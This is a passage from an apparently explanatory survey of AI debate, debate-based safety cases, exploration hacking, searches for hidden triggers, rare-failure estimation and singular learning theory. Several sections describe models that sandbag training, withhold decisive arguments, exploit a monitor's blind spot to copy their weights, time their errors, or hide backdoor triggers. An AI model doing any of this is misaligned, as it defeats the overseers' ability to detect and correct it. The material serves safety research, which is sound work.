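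However, the smaller the reward, the more precise Bob has to be. With five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed about 0.088 if ρ is 1.5 but only 0.0014 if ρ is 3, so Bob's error has to be 64 times smaller in the second case. His computation grows with the square of the precision he needs, so he has to do about 4,000 times as much work. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, the guaranteed reward falls tenfold with each level. In ordinary debate, Bob's chance of finding a single flaw by choosing branches at random falls just as fast.

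The revised paper's claims about efficiency are less well supported. The main theorem still assumes that doubts at least halve at each level, which is impossible under the appendix's measure of stability. The new proof therefore does not show that debate takes far less work than checking the whole argument.

### How much the new protocol solves

Barnes was impressed by the theory but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original account because the honest arguments in those examples were not stable. She pointed out that the original definition excludes any proof in which every step must be right. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

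She still hopes that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, or that someone finds a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Mathematicians, for instance, can often tell quickly that a step in a proof is false, even if a full check would take far longer. A debate about such a proof could be trustworthy even if it were long and unstable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by replacing each judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. If three independent sources are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if all three copied the same report, the vote is no more reliable than one source. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so the judge has to establish it some other way or the debaters have to argue about it too. If the judge wrongly treats the sources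 as independent, the vote can make a false conclusion look well supported, so stability can also affect whether dishonest arguments succeed.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If only Alice knows which subclaim is flawed, she can choose that one and exploit the flaw. Irving proposes using similar models for the two players and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. He accepts that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model.

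A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people consistently overestimated how probable pleasant claims are. Alice could steer the debate towards such claims, and Bob would lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic human errors are a big issue. Debate is a shortcut to the verdict people would reach if they checked every branch, so it doesn't help if that verdict would be wrong. He was particularly worried about using debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

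Proving that a good strategy for Bob exists also doesn't give developers a way to find it. The proof builds the strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Because the strategy grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, Alice can split her claim into only a few at a time.

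### Experiments with language models

Early experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The debaters could include verified quotations from it. Model judges answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88% when they read a debate, compared with 48% and 60% without one. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were also more accurate with a debate than without one when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no extra information.

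This difference matters because one good quotation can settle a question for someone who hasn't read the text, whereas a future judge may have all the relevant information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes a related criticism of the earlier experiments, and tries to create a gap in ability as well. It keeps the debater the same and varies the judges, who include people without expertise in the subject and weaker models. It also records each judge's belief before the debate to measure whether the debate changed the judge's mind in the right direction. It reports that debate did so for people but not for the weaker models.

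If that result holds up, many cheaper experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may be poor guides to how people would judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to weak judges. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, to see which gives the most accurate rewards for training a stronger model. The two findings may be compatible, because a weak judge could do better with debate than with one-sided advice and still fail to correct the mistakes it started with.

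*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes a 2025 study that compared oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, oversight succeeded most often in debate. But in all four games, it became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger.

Advisers may not need to argue against each other to help a judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used stronger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to advise two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In 10 of 12 conditions, the judges were more accurate when the advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. These models are fairly old, and the advisers were not trained to win. Cooperation might work less well with a model that has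 been rewarded for misleading the judge.

All this evidence comes from short debates. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that models in 2024 and early 2025 couldn't manage more than about two rounds, while the original proposal was for dozens. In June 2026 he said that accuracy still dropped sharply after a few turns. The invoice example needed ten rounds to reach something the judge could check, so a two-round debate hardly tests the mechanism described in the proofs. Models may also be too weak at long arguments to produce the obfuscation that Barnes saw in people. If so, good results now would be little evidence that debate works with stronger models.

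Irving and Barnes both criticise how researchers have tested debate since Barnes's experiments. Irving thinks later studies were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would rather have well-trained human judges engage closely with each debate, and test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. That requires many examples, which encourages researchers to keep each one quick and shallow.

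Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, suggested a harder test. The debaters see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question. It is unclear what independent evidence would look like here, so the task is a useful test of how often stable arguments exist.

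Some evidence suggests that the incentives in prover-estimator debate are hard to turn into working training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in games of this kind and found that they settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others reached a stalemate that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that gradient-based training may not be able to find an equilibrium that is good in theory.

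Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. This might prevent her from exploiting his weaknesses, but it can't help if the players never try the arguments that would win. A model that deliberately avoided those arguments would be exploration hacking, and this might not be visible in the debate itself.

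## How much interpretability debate needs

Debate could reward honesty and still fail to produce an honest model, because training can reinforce only the arguments that the debaters try. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this a major gap in their argument and expect to need new white-box methods to close it. Most of the remaining argument depends on proofs, human judges and how a company uses the model, and interpretability can help much less with those parts.

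A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched theirs to find out what evidence is missing. They don't think current techniques could support a strong safety case.

### The four claims

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To show that this won't happen, the developers have to defend four claims:

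1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best possible strategies.
2. When they play that well, they give wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debaters' behaviour only partly supports claim 1. Developers can see that the debaters' rewards have levelled off and that their arguments look reasonable, but both would also be true if the debaters had settled on mediocre strategies and never tried better ones.

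Claim 2 depends mostly on theory. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge, or a model imitating one, about every branch. A proof has to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers, and obfuscated arguments make this hard to prove. The developers must also show that the imaginary process would give correct answers. They can compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may judge worse on questions that nobody can check. Looking inside the debaters wouldn't settle whether the human judges are right. Looking inside the model that imitates the judges might help, since it could misrepresent their views on purpose.

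For claim 3, the company continues to hold debates about the agent's answers and actions and to retrain the agent on the results. If a new kind of question raises the error rate, the debates should expose the errors and training should correct them. This process needs no interpretability of its own, but it has the same weakness as claim 1, because a model that avoids an argument in training can keep avoiding it afterwards.

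Claim 4 is mainly about the datacentre. The developers estimate how many bad actions a successful sabotage would take and show that the agent can't make that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes five errors. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will have five or more. But an agent that chooses when to make errors could make five in every fifth run and none in the others, with the same average rate. UK AISI acknowledges in its research agenda that an advanced model might control where its failures fall. The developers therefore need a limit on the errors in each run, which an average over many runs doesn't provide.

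### The argument nobody makes

Suppose Alice and Bob, both played by the same model, debate whether a company's new monitor would catch an AI agent that copies its own weights. Alice says it would. Bob could win by pointing out that the monitor ignores one type of network connection. The model knows this, but it has picked up a goal that the gap helps it achieve. If Bob mentioned the gap, training would make him more likely to reveal such flaws again, and the company would fix the monitor. So Bob makes weaker arguments and loses. The judge accepts a false answer, and training rewards Alice for giving it.

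This is exploration hacking. If Bob makes the decisive argument once in 100 million debates, a training run of a million debates has only about a 1% chance of including it. The scores do little to reveal the omission, because in ordinary debate the two players' rewards add up to zero whether or not both have left out the best argument.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether models can resist training in this way. They fine-tuned open models to underperform on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward good performance on the same tasks. Some models stayed close to their low starting scores, even while they went on learning in other contexts. Resistance worked best when a model followed one fixed rule for giving bad answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward R with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt:

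advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If every answer earns the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce. Training was harder to resist on tasks that gave partial credit, because different attempts earned different scores. Debate can also produce a range of scores, but this is only mildly reassuring, because Bob can compete hard in every debate while leaving out a single kind of argument, and his rewards may still rise normally.

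Jang and colleagues could detect that their models were underperforming with a monitor that read only the outputs, and could quickly restore the suppressed abilities by fine-tuning on good examples. Neither result carries over easily to debate. The monitor was reading models that had learned to reason openly about underperforming, and fine-tuning would require examples of a counterargument that both debaters avoid, which nobody has. A white-box test looks more relevant. When the researchers added random noise to the weights, performance on the suppressed tasks briefly improved before it deteriorated, while performance on other tasks only got worse.

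None of these experiments involved debate, and the researchers had trained the models to resist. They also audited leading models and found that several could reason about resisting training if they knew enough about it, but many didn't act on that reasoning.

### Six ideas for an exploration guarantee

Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters haven't missed strategies that would earn high reward. They "strongly expect that novel whitebox techniques will be necessary", but only two of their six suggestions clearly require studying the network's internals.

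Another method is to have a trusted model write many versions of each argument and keep the best. Suppose Bob wins 40% of his debates, but the best of 100 attempts by the trusted model would have won 60%. Bob is then missing reward that he could probably have found. If there is no gap, the developers learn less, because the trusted model may not be clever enough to think of the missing argument.

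They could also freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward falls sharply, she had been leaving openings she could have closed. If it holds up, Buhl and colleagues count that as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But if Bob shares her unintended aim, he will keep avoiding the argument, and her reward will hold up even if she is exploration hacking. Starting Bob from a different model would be safer.

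Developers could also train a separate model to predict how much more reward a debater would get from further exploration. This model would need training examples where the answer had already been measured, and it might predict poorly for a debater that deliberately hides its options. Another approach is to experiment on model organisms, find techniques that force them to explore, and argue that the same techniques work on the real debaters. Jang and colleagues have begun this work, though stealthier models would be a better test.

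Both white-box suggestions use the network itself as evidence about untried strategies. A heuristic explanation would estimate whether training stopped improving because the debaters had found the best strategies or because they had failed to explore. A method from singular learning theory would use structure in the weights to look for extra training data with an unusually large effect on reward. If a small amount of such data would make Bob much better, he may have been close to a strategy he was avoiding.

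All six ideas avoid having to define "scheming", which is awkward to do. The developers only have to ask whether the model could be earning more reward, which is a much more precise question. But the answer is useful only if the reward is sound, because a debater that explores thoroughly will find any weakness in the judge.

### Searching for bad contexts

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes a more concrete problem. A model behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one, and the task is to find that related context. In the monitor example, the first context is the debate as it stands, with Alice ahead, and the second is the same debate after somebody adds the point about network connections.

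They expect the search to need internal access, but anyone can confirm the result from outputs. To do this, developers add the argument to the transcript, let the debate continue and see whether the verdict changes. If the search takes a lot of computing power, developers can run it occasionally and train the debaters on what it finds. These findings would also supply the missing examples for fine-tuning.

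Finding a bad context, a piece of text that makes a model behave badly, may be easier than eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose a method reads a model's activations and reports that the model believes a hidden ball is red. Without independent evidence, nobody can tell whether the method has found the model's belief or something correlated with it. Developers can check a bad context by running the model on it. This advantage holds only where they can recognise bad behaviour, so in debate it still depends on the judge.

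A model might also know that a bad context exists without being able to write it down. Irving and colleagues accept this but think solving the other cases would remove a lot of the risk.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested some searches of this type on small models with hidden triggers. Their main method changes a prompt one token at a time, using gradients to pick promising changes, and tries to increase

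f(prompt) + λ × (average log-probability of its tokens).

Here f measures how strongly the prompt produces the wanted output or activation, and the second term keeps the text natural. When f measured the bad output itself, the search found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a longer one. A partly correct password has no effect on the output, so f provides no signal to guide the search toward the full password. The search also failed on a model that gave wrong answers when a system log suggested an audit.

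The researchers then trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger and searched for prompts that activated it. The resulting prompts made the model underperform in nearly 100% of cases. That is a large gain from very little interpretability. But they had trained the probe on examples of the trigger, and developers who suspect an unknown counterargument have no such examples. Bloom suggests first using methods that need no labels to look for internal changes with large effects on behaviour, and then finding natural text that produces the same activations.

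### If every model has a bad context

A commenter on the proposal raised the serious objection that a language model will write almost anything if its input is optimised enough, so a search will always find some context that makes the model behave badly, even if it has no bad aims. Another participant agreed that this is a problem, but saw a meaningful difference between a model that an attacker can push into sustained bad behaviour and one that would end up there on its own, given ordinary inputs. Nobody in the discussion had a full definition of that difference.

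Developers could restrict the search to plausible text, or to realistic situations in which the model reasons as it normally would. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) takes this approach with agents that operate computers. It makes small changes to the wording of ordinary tasks while keeping the instructions harmless and realistic, so a malicious request can't explain any harm that follows. But natural wording doesn't rule out tricks. In one of Graham and colleagues' tests, the search had to make "rash" a likely description of a healthcare plan, and it added "shingles" to bring up the medical meaning.

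In debate, the judge can reject a string of gibberish that makes Alice concede, because it isn't a counterargument. An argument that wins by playing on the judge's biases is harder to exclude, because it would look like the kind of argument the search was meant to find.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

If a search for bad behaviour finds none, we still don't know how likely the behaviour is, and ordinary sampling needs too many tests to estimate this when the behaviour is rare. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where much of this work began, wants to estimate such probabilities by analysing the network. ARC says its longer-term plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

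A heuristic argument produces an estimate by assuming things are unrelated, then adjusting for any reasons to think otherwise. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong. A computer can construct and check the argument, so it could in principle explain a whole network without a person needing to understand the explanation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) presents heuristic arguments as a third option that might be easier than interpretability or formal verification, though it warns that success isn't obvious.

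Early results on language models were modest. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared ways of estimating how often small models produce a particular rare output. The better of two methods that extrapolate from activations had average error scores of 3.8 and 4.9 on two models. Importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the output and then corrects for that bias, had lower scores of 2.2 and 3.2. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the white-box methods still beat naive sampling.

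According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling. ARC conjectures that a method that analyses the network's structure can match or beat sampling on anything sampling can estimate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this in a simple case, networks of MLP layers with random weights. To see the idea, take a neuron that computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then z is also normal, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is

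5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Finding this does not require running any inputs, whereas an average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03. In later layers the activations no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method also tracks numbers that describe how they deviate from that distribution, and updates them layer by layer.

With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a mean squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same computing power. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computing power as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

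These networks were untrained, which limits what the result means for alignment. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random weights. For trained networks, they suggest separating the structure that training adds to the weights from the remaining randomness, and they think this will probably require the training history. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to some random problems in mathematics, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

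*Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, doubts that any of this will scale. In its example, an AI causes a catastrophe only when a prompt has three properties at once, each of which appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is 8 in a trillion. But if each one raises the chance of the next to 1%, the true chance is 2,500 times higher. This correlation comes from the prompts people write, so analysing the network may not reveal it.

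A more troubling case is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can yet compute those factors, and they are extremely unlikely to appear in any realistic set of prompts. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of bad behavior would therefore be close to zero, and training the model to lower that probability would leave its plan to misbehave intact. A search for contexts that trigger bad behavior would also fail.

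According to the essay, ARC usually replies that the estimates only need to be as good as what the model knows. The former researcher never managed to work out what this means. On the clearest reading, developers would have to extract a scheming model's own estimate of when its signal will arrive, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. This is a strong criticism of using the estimates to certify a model. An exploration guarantee requires less, because developers only need to know whether untried arguments would earn more reward in debates like the ones they hold.

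### Showing the judge what is inside

In 2020 Hubinger proposed giving debaters transparency tools so that they could examine each other's internals and use what they found as evidence. A system as capable as the one being examined would then do the interpreting. The judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each finding.

Suppose Bob shows the judge that a lie detector with the Apollo probe's corrected rates (73.2% of lies caught, 1% false alarms) flagged one of Alice's statements. If the judge had thought there was a 10% chance that Alice was lying, that estimate should rise to about 89%. But if Alice made 50 honest statements and false alarms are independent, there is about a 40% chance that the detector flagged at least one, and Bob will pick that one to show. The judge needs to see all the readings, or to choose before the debate starts which ones to see.

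Probes could help with some obfuscated arguments, such as the false proof that a number is prime. Probing Alice's beliefs about the individual steps wouldn't reveal the flaw, because she doesn't know which step is false. But a reliable probe of her belief about the conclusion would show that she doesn't believe it. A probe that reliable would come close to eliciting latent knowledge, though, and the judge would hardly need the debate for such questions.

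Readings might also show that Bob has an argument in mind that he isn't making. If the Jacobian lens kept showing "network" while Bob talked about something else, the judge could ask him about that word. The debate could then test his answer in the usual way.

If interpretability readings influence the verdict, they also influence the reward, so training could again teach the models to evade them. The developers could instead use the readings only to choose which debates to inspect more closely.

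### What each level could supply

The table is this reference's own synthesis. It lists what each level of understanding might add to the four claims, assuming the methods work considerably better than they do now.

| Level | 1. Debaters play well | 2. Good play gives right answers | 3. Errors stay rare in use | 4. Rare errors are tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rewards have levelled off; some missed strategies found by rival models | Proofs, and trials of human judges | Continued debate and retraining | Isolation, resets and threat modelling |
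| Probes | A clue that a debater is holding back | A clue that the imitation judge is misreporting | Warning between rounds of retraining | A trigger for stopping a run |
| Feature dictionaries | Topics that debaters may be avoiding | Faults in the imitation judge's training data | Concepts that were absent in training | Little |
| Guided search for bad contexts | Missing arguments that a judge can check | Inputs that mislead the imitation judge | Failures to train on before they occur | Examples of what the agent might attempt |
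| Heuristic explanations | An estimate of the reward left in untried strategies | Little, since they don't supply the right answers | A failure rate for a stated set of inputs | The chance of a catastrophe that someone has defined |
| Complete account | Whether the model is avoiding better strategies | What the imitation judge computes, but not whether people judge well | How the model would act on new inputs | What the agent would try, but not whether the datacentre would stop it |

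Probes and dictionaries can suggest what to investigate, but they can't support claim 1 on their own, because a detector that doesn't fire may have missed the concept. Guided search is the lowest level in the table whose successes don't depend on trusting the interpretation, since the judge can check the argument the search finds.

Its failures can count as evidence too, if the developers know how often it works. Suppose it finds a missing counterargument with probability s whenever there is one, and it finds none in n randomly chosen debates. By the rule of three, the share of debates with a missing counterargument is then, with 95% confidence, at most about

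3 / (n × s).

With 3,000 debates, the limit is 0.2% if the search works half the time and 2% if it works 5% of the time. So the search doesn't have to be complete, or even very good. But s, how often the search works, is hard to measure. Developers can measure it on model organisms, but if the real debaters hide arguments in a way the search never detects, s is zero and the formula gives no limit.

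### Low stakes and high stakes

A limit of 0.2% might be enough in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before the developers correct the model. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, Buhl and colleagues' limit on the average loss per decision is

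ρk/√T + ρε′.

The first term shrinks as the company keeps using and retraining the agent. The second remains because debate goes wrong in a share ε′ of cases. If one decision can cost at most £1,000 and ε′ is 0.1%, the second term is £1 per decision. When decisions carry such low stakes, a partial interpretability tool that makes exploration hacking unlikely could be enough, if the other claims hold.

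In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can cause a disaster, so ρ is enormous and retraining comes too late. Claim 4 therefore fails by definition, and online training no longer supports claim 3. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error. The agent might also have behaved well in training to reach a high-stakes setting.

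Buhl and colleagues suggest three ideas for this case, though they are far from confident in them. The company could hold debates about many possible actions before the agent takes one, which they think might restore claim 3 but would only partly help with claim 4. A method for finding bad contexts could generate realistic situations to train on in advance. People may also be less likely to misjudge the most serious errors, so the ones they do misjudge would be mostly harmless.

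Interpretability would have to do much more here, because a single bad context may be enough to cause a failure, and a search that finds half of them misses the rest. A heuristic estimate would have to cover inputs that nobody expects, including triggers chosen to be impossible to find in advance. This requires a worst-case tool in Hubinger's sense, and none of the methods tested so far is close to being one.

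Some very consequential work might still count as low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early, carefully contained systems could do alignment research that makes later systems safer. If so, the first useful version of debate might need only a moderately good tool for claim 1.

None of this work establishes the minimum amount of interpretability that debate needs. UK AISI says that preventing exploration hacking "likely requires some whitebox understanding", and that a way to find bad contexts would help even without fully decompiling the network. Both claims are unproven expert judgements. To establish a minimum, researchers would have to show that some level of understanding is enough for an exploration guarantee and that anything less, including comparison with rival models, is not enough.

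## Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT) is one approach that might help show whether a debater is missing arguments it could make. Researchers who use it want to understand how training data shapes a model's internal structure, and through that its behaviour, well enough to predict the effects of changing the data. They hope to do this without decoding each circuit.

Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, and Timaeus, a research nonprofit announced in October 2023, has led its application to AI alignment. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and members of UK AISI's alignment team had founded the nonprofit now called Resolution. People from Timaeus or Resolution ran most of the experiments described below.

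### Flat and steep solutions

A network's loss landscape is the graph of its loss over all possible weights, and training moves downhill on it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, the core premise of singular learning theory (SLT) is that training data determines the geometry of this landscape.

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. In a regular model, different parameters give different predictions, and changing the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular. For example, a network that computes y = abx from two weights a and b gives y = 6x when the weights are 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6.

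The learning coefficient λ measures how much freedom the weights have near a solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define it by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Then halve ε and see how much of the volume is left:

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

In a model with a single weight w and loss w², the loss is below 0.0001 when w lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a width of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, it is below 0.0001 when w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a width of 0.2. For a loss threshold ε, the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4). Halving ε multiplies the first by 2^(−1/2) and the second by 2^(−1/4), so λ is 1/2 for w² and lower, at 1/4, for w⁴, which is flatter around its minimum.

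A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, but a singular model can have a much lower value. The network y = abx has two weights, a and b, but only their product affects the output, so near a = 2 and b = 3 its λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

### Free energy

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability, which after n training examples is proportional to

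φ(w) · exp(−nL(w)),

where φ(w) is the probability before training and L(w) is the average loss on the examples. The free energy F of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the region's total, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. Watanabe proved that near a solution, leaving out smaller terms,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The second term comes from the volume of low-loss weights. The factor exp(−nL) becomes tiny once the loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum, so only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

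With 10,000 examples, 1/n is 0.0001, the threshold in the one-weight example. If a model could reach the same loss by a w² solution or a w⁴ solution, the flatter w⁴ solution would be about ten times as probable, even without a built-in preference for flatness, because the range of weights that work is ten times as wide. The formula gives the same answer, since (1/2 − 1/4) × ln 10,000 ≈ 2.3, which is ln 10.

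When the losses differ, the solution the learner favours also depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. Their free energies are 0.11n + 10 ln n and 0.10n + 50 ln n. The first is lower for fewer than about 43,000 examples, so the learner favours the simpler, less accurate solution until it has more data than that, and then switches to the second. This is a reason to expect learning to happen in stages, with sudden changes between solutions that differ in complexity.

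### Estimating the coefficient

A real network has many solutions, and training finds one of them. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient, which uses only the volume near the trained weights w*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the coordinates used to describe the weights.

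Mathematicians can calculate the coefficient exactly only for fairly simple networks, such as deep linear networks, in which every layer just multiplies by a matrix. For some three-layer networks, they have only upper bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends these bounds to more cases. For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling.

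Lau and colleagues' method starts at w* and takes many small steps, each a step downhill plus some random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The noise pushes the weights around, the gradient pulls them back towards low loss, and an extra pull keeps them near w*. In the long run the sampler should visit each w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

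where β sets how strongly a high loss repels the sampler, and γ sets the pull towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the visited weights − loss at w*).

The same noise raises the loss less in a flat region than in a steep one. For the one-weight models, if γ is negligible, the average rise is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the estimates are exactly 1/2 and 1/4. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates for real networks reflected differences in complexity due to the choice of training method.

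Researchers can repeat the estimate on checkpoints saved during training. Hoogland and colleagues did this with small transformers in 2024 and argued that the flatness of the loss landscape drives the models to develop in stages. It is an open question whether such measurements could give developers useful warnings. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, asks whether local learning coefficients could predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty.

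### Susceptibilities

A single λ for a whole network doesn't show what any part of it does. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow a more detailed measurement from physics called susceptibility. A material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes when the surrounding field gets slightly stronger. Similarly, they change the training data slightly and measure how one component of the network, such as an attention head, responds.

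Let q be the original data and q′ some other data, such as legal text or one particular sentence. The mixture (1 − h)q + hq′ contains a small share h of the new data. Let φ be how much the overall loss rises when the sampler varies only the component's weights and keeps the rest fixed. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ, and it works out as

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

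where L′ is the loss on the new data and the covariance is over the sampled weights. Nobody has to retrain the model on the changed data. Researchers sample weights near w* on the original data, record both losses at each sample and see whether they rise and fall together.

Suppose q′ is a sentence in which the next word is "cat". A head was probably helping to predict "cat" if the disturbances to it that most damage the model overall also make "cat" less likely, and probably suppressing "cat" if they make it more likely. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average susceptibility over many tokens. A negative susceptibility then indicates that the head helps to predict the word, and a positive one indicates that the head suppresses it.

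They measured this for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, in a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no MLPs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation in the responses. The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was much the same for every head and seemed to reflect where words begin and end.

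The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, from the other heads in all four copies of the model that the researchers trained from different random starting points. A third pattern partly matched the heads that predict closing brackets. Earlier researchers had already found these heads by removing them one at a time, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery. Someone who didn't know about the induction circuit might well have ignored a pattern that accounted for 0.4% of the variation.

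The responses also change as the model learns. *Structural Inference* studied the trained model, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed the same model through training. The model's responses to repeated phrases and brackets were small at first, then grew quickly.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They measured 780,000 tokens in context and grouped those that produced similar responses across the attention heads, which gave 510 clusters. The same token often fell into different clusters when it had different uses. For instance, an asterisk that meant multiplication was in a different cluster from one that marked italics. Different tokens with the same use could also share a cluster, as the letters h, u, y, o and w did when each was a variable after a multiplication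 sign.

About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched a feature in sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model. The overlap between two such different methods is encouraging, but both could have picked up regularities in text without showing how the model uses them. When Gordon and colleagues measured responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters from the small model remained coherent. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although one would expect a larger model to distinguish more patterns.

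### Choosing data

If researchers can measure how each piece of data affects a model, they can also work backwards from a change they want to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with a row for each property of the model and a column for each training example. A small change dh in the weights given to the examples should then change the properties by

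dμ = χ dh.

The pseudoinverse of χ gives the smallest reweighting that should achieve a desired change. Suppose each unit of extra weight raises some property by 3 for one example and by 1 for another, and a developer wants the property to fall by 1. The smallest change takes 0.3 off the first example's weight and 0.1 off the second's.

The researchers tried this on the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They found the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit and retrained the model with those tokens given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. At zero weight, the induction heads barely formed. At four times the weight, they formed earlier, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two. This is not very surprising, because a model that isn't rewarded for predicting repeated phrases is unlikely to learn to do it. But the researchers selected the tokens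 from measurements of the model, without writing a rule to find repetitions.

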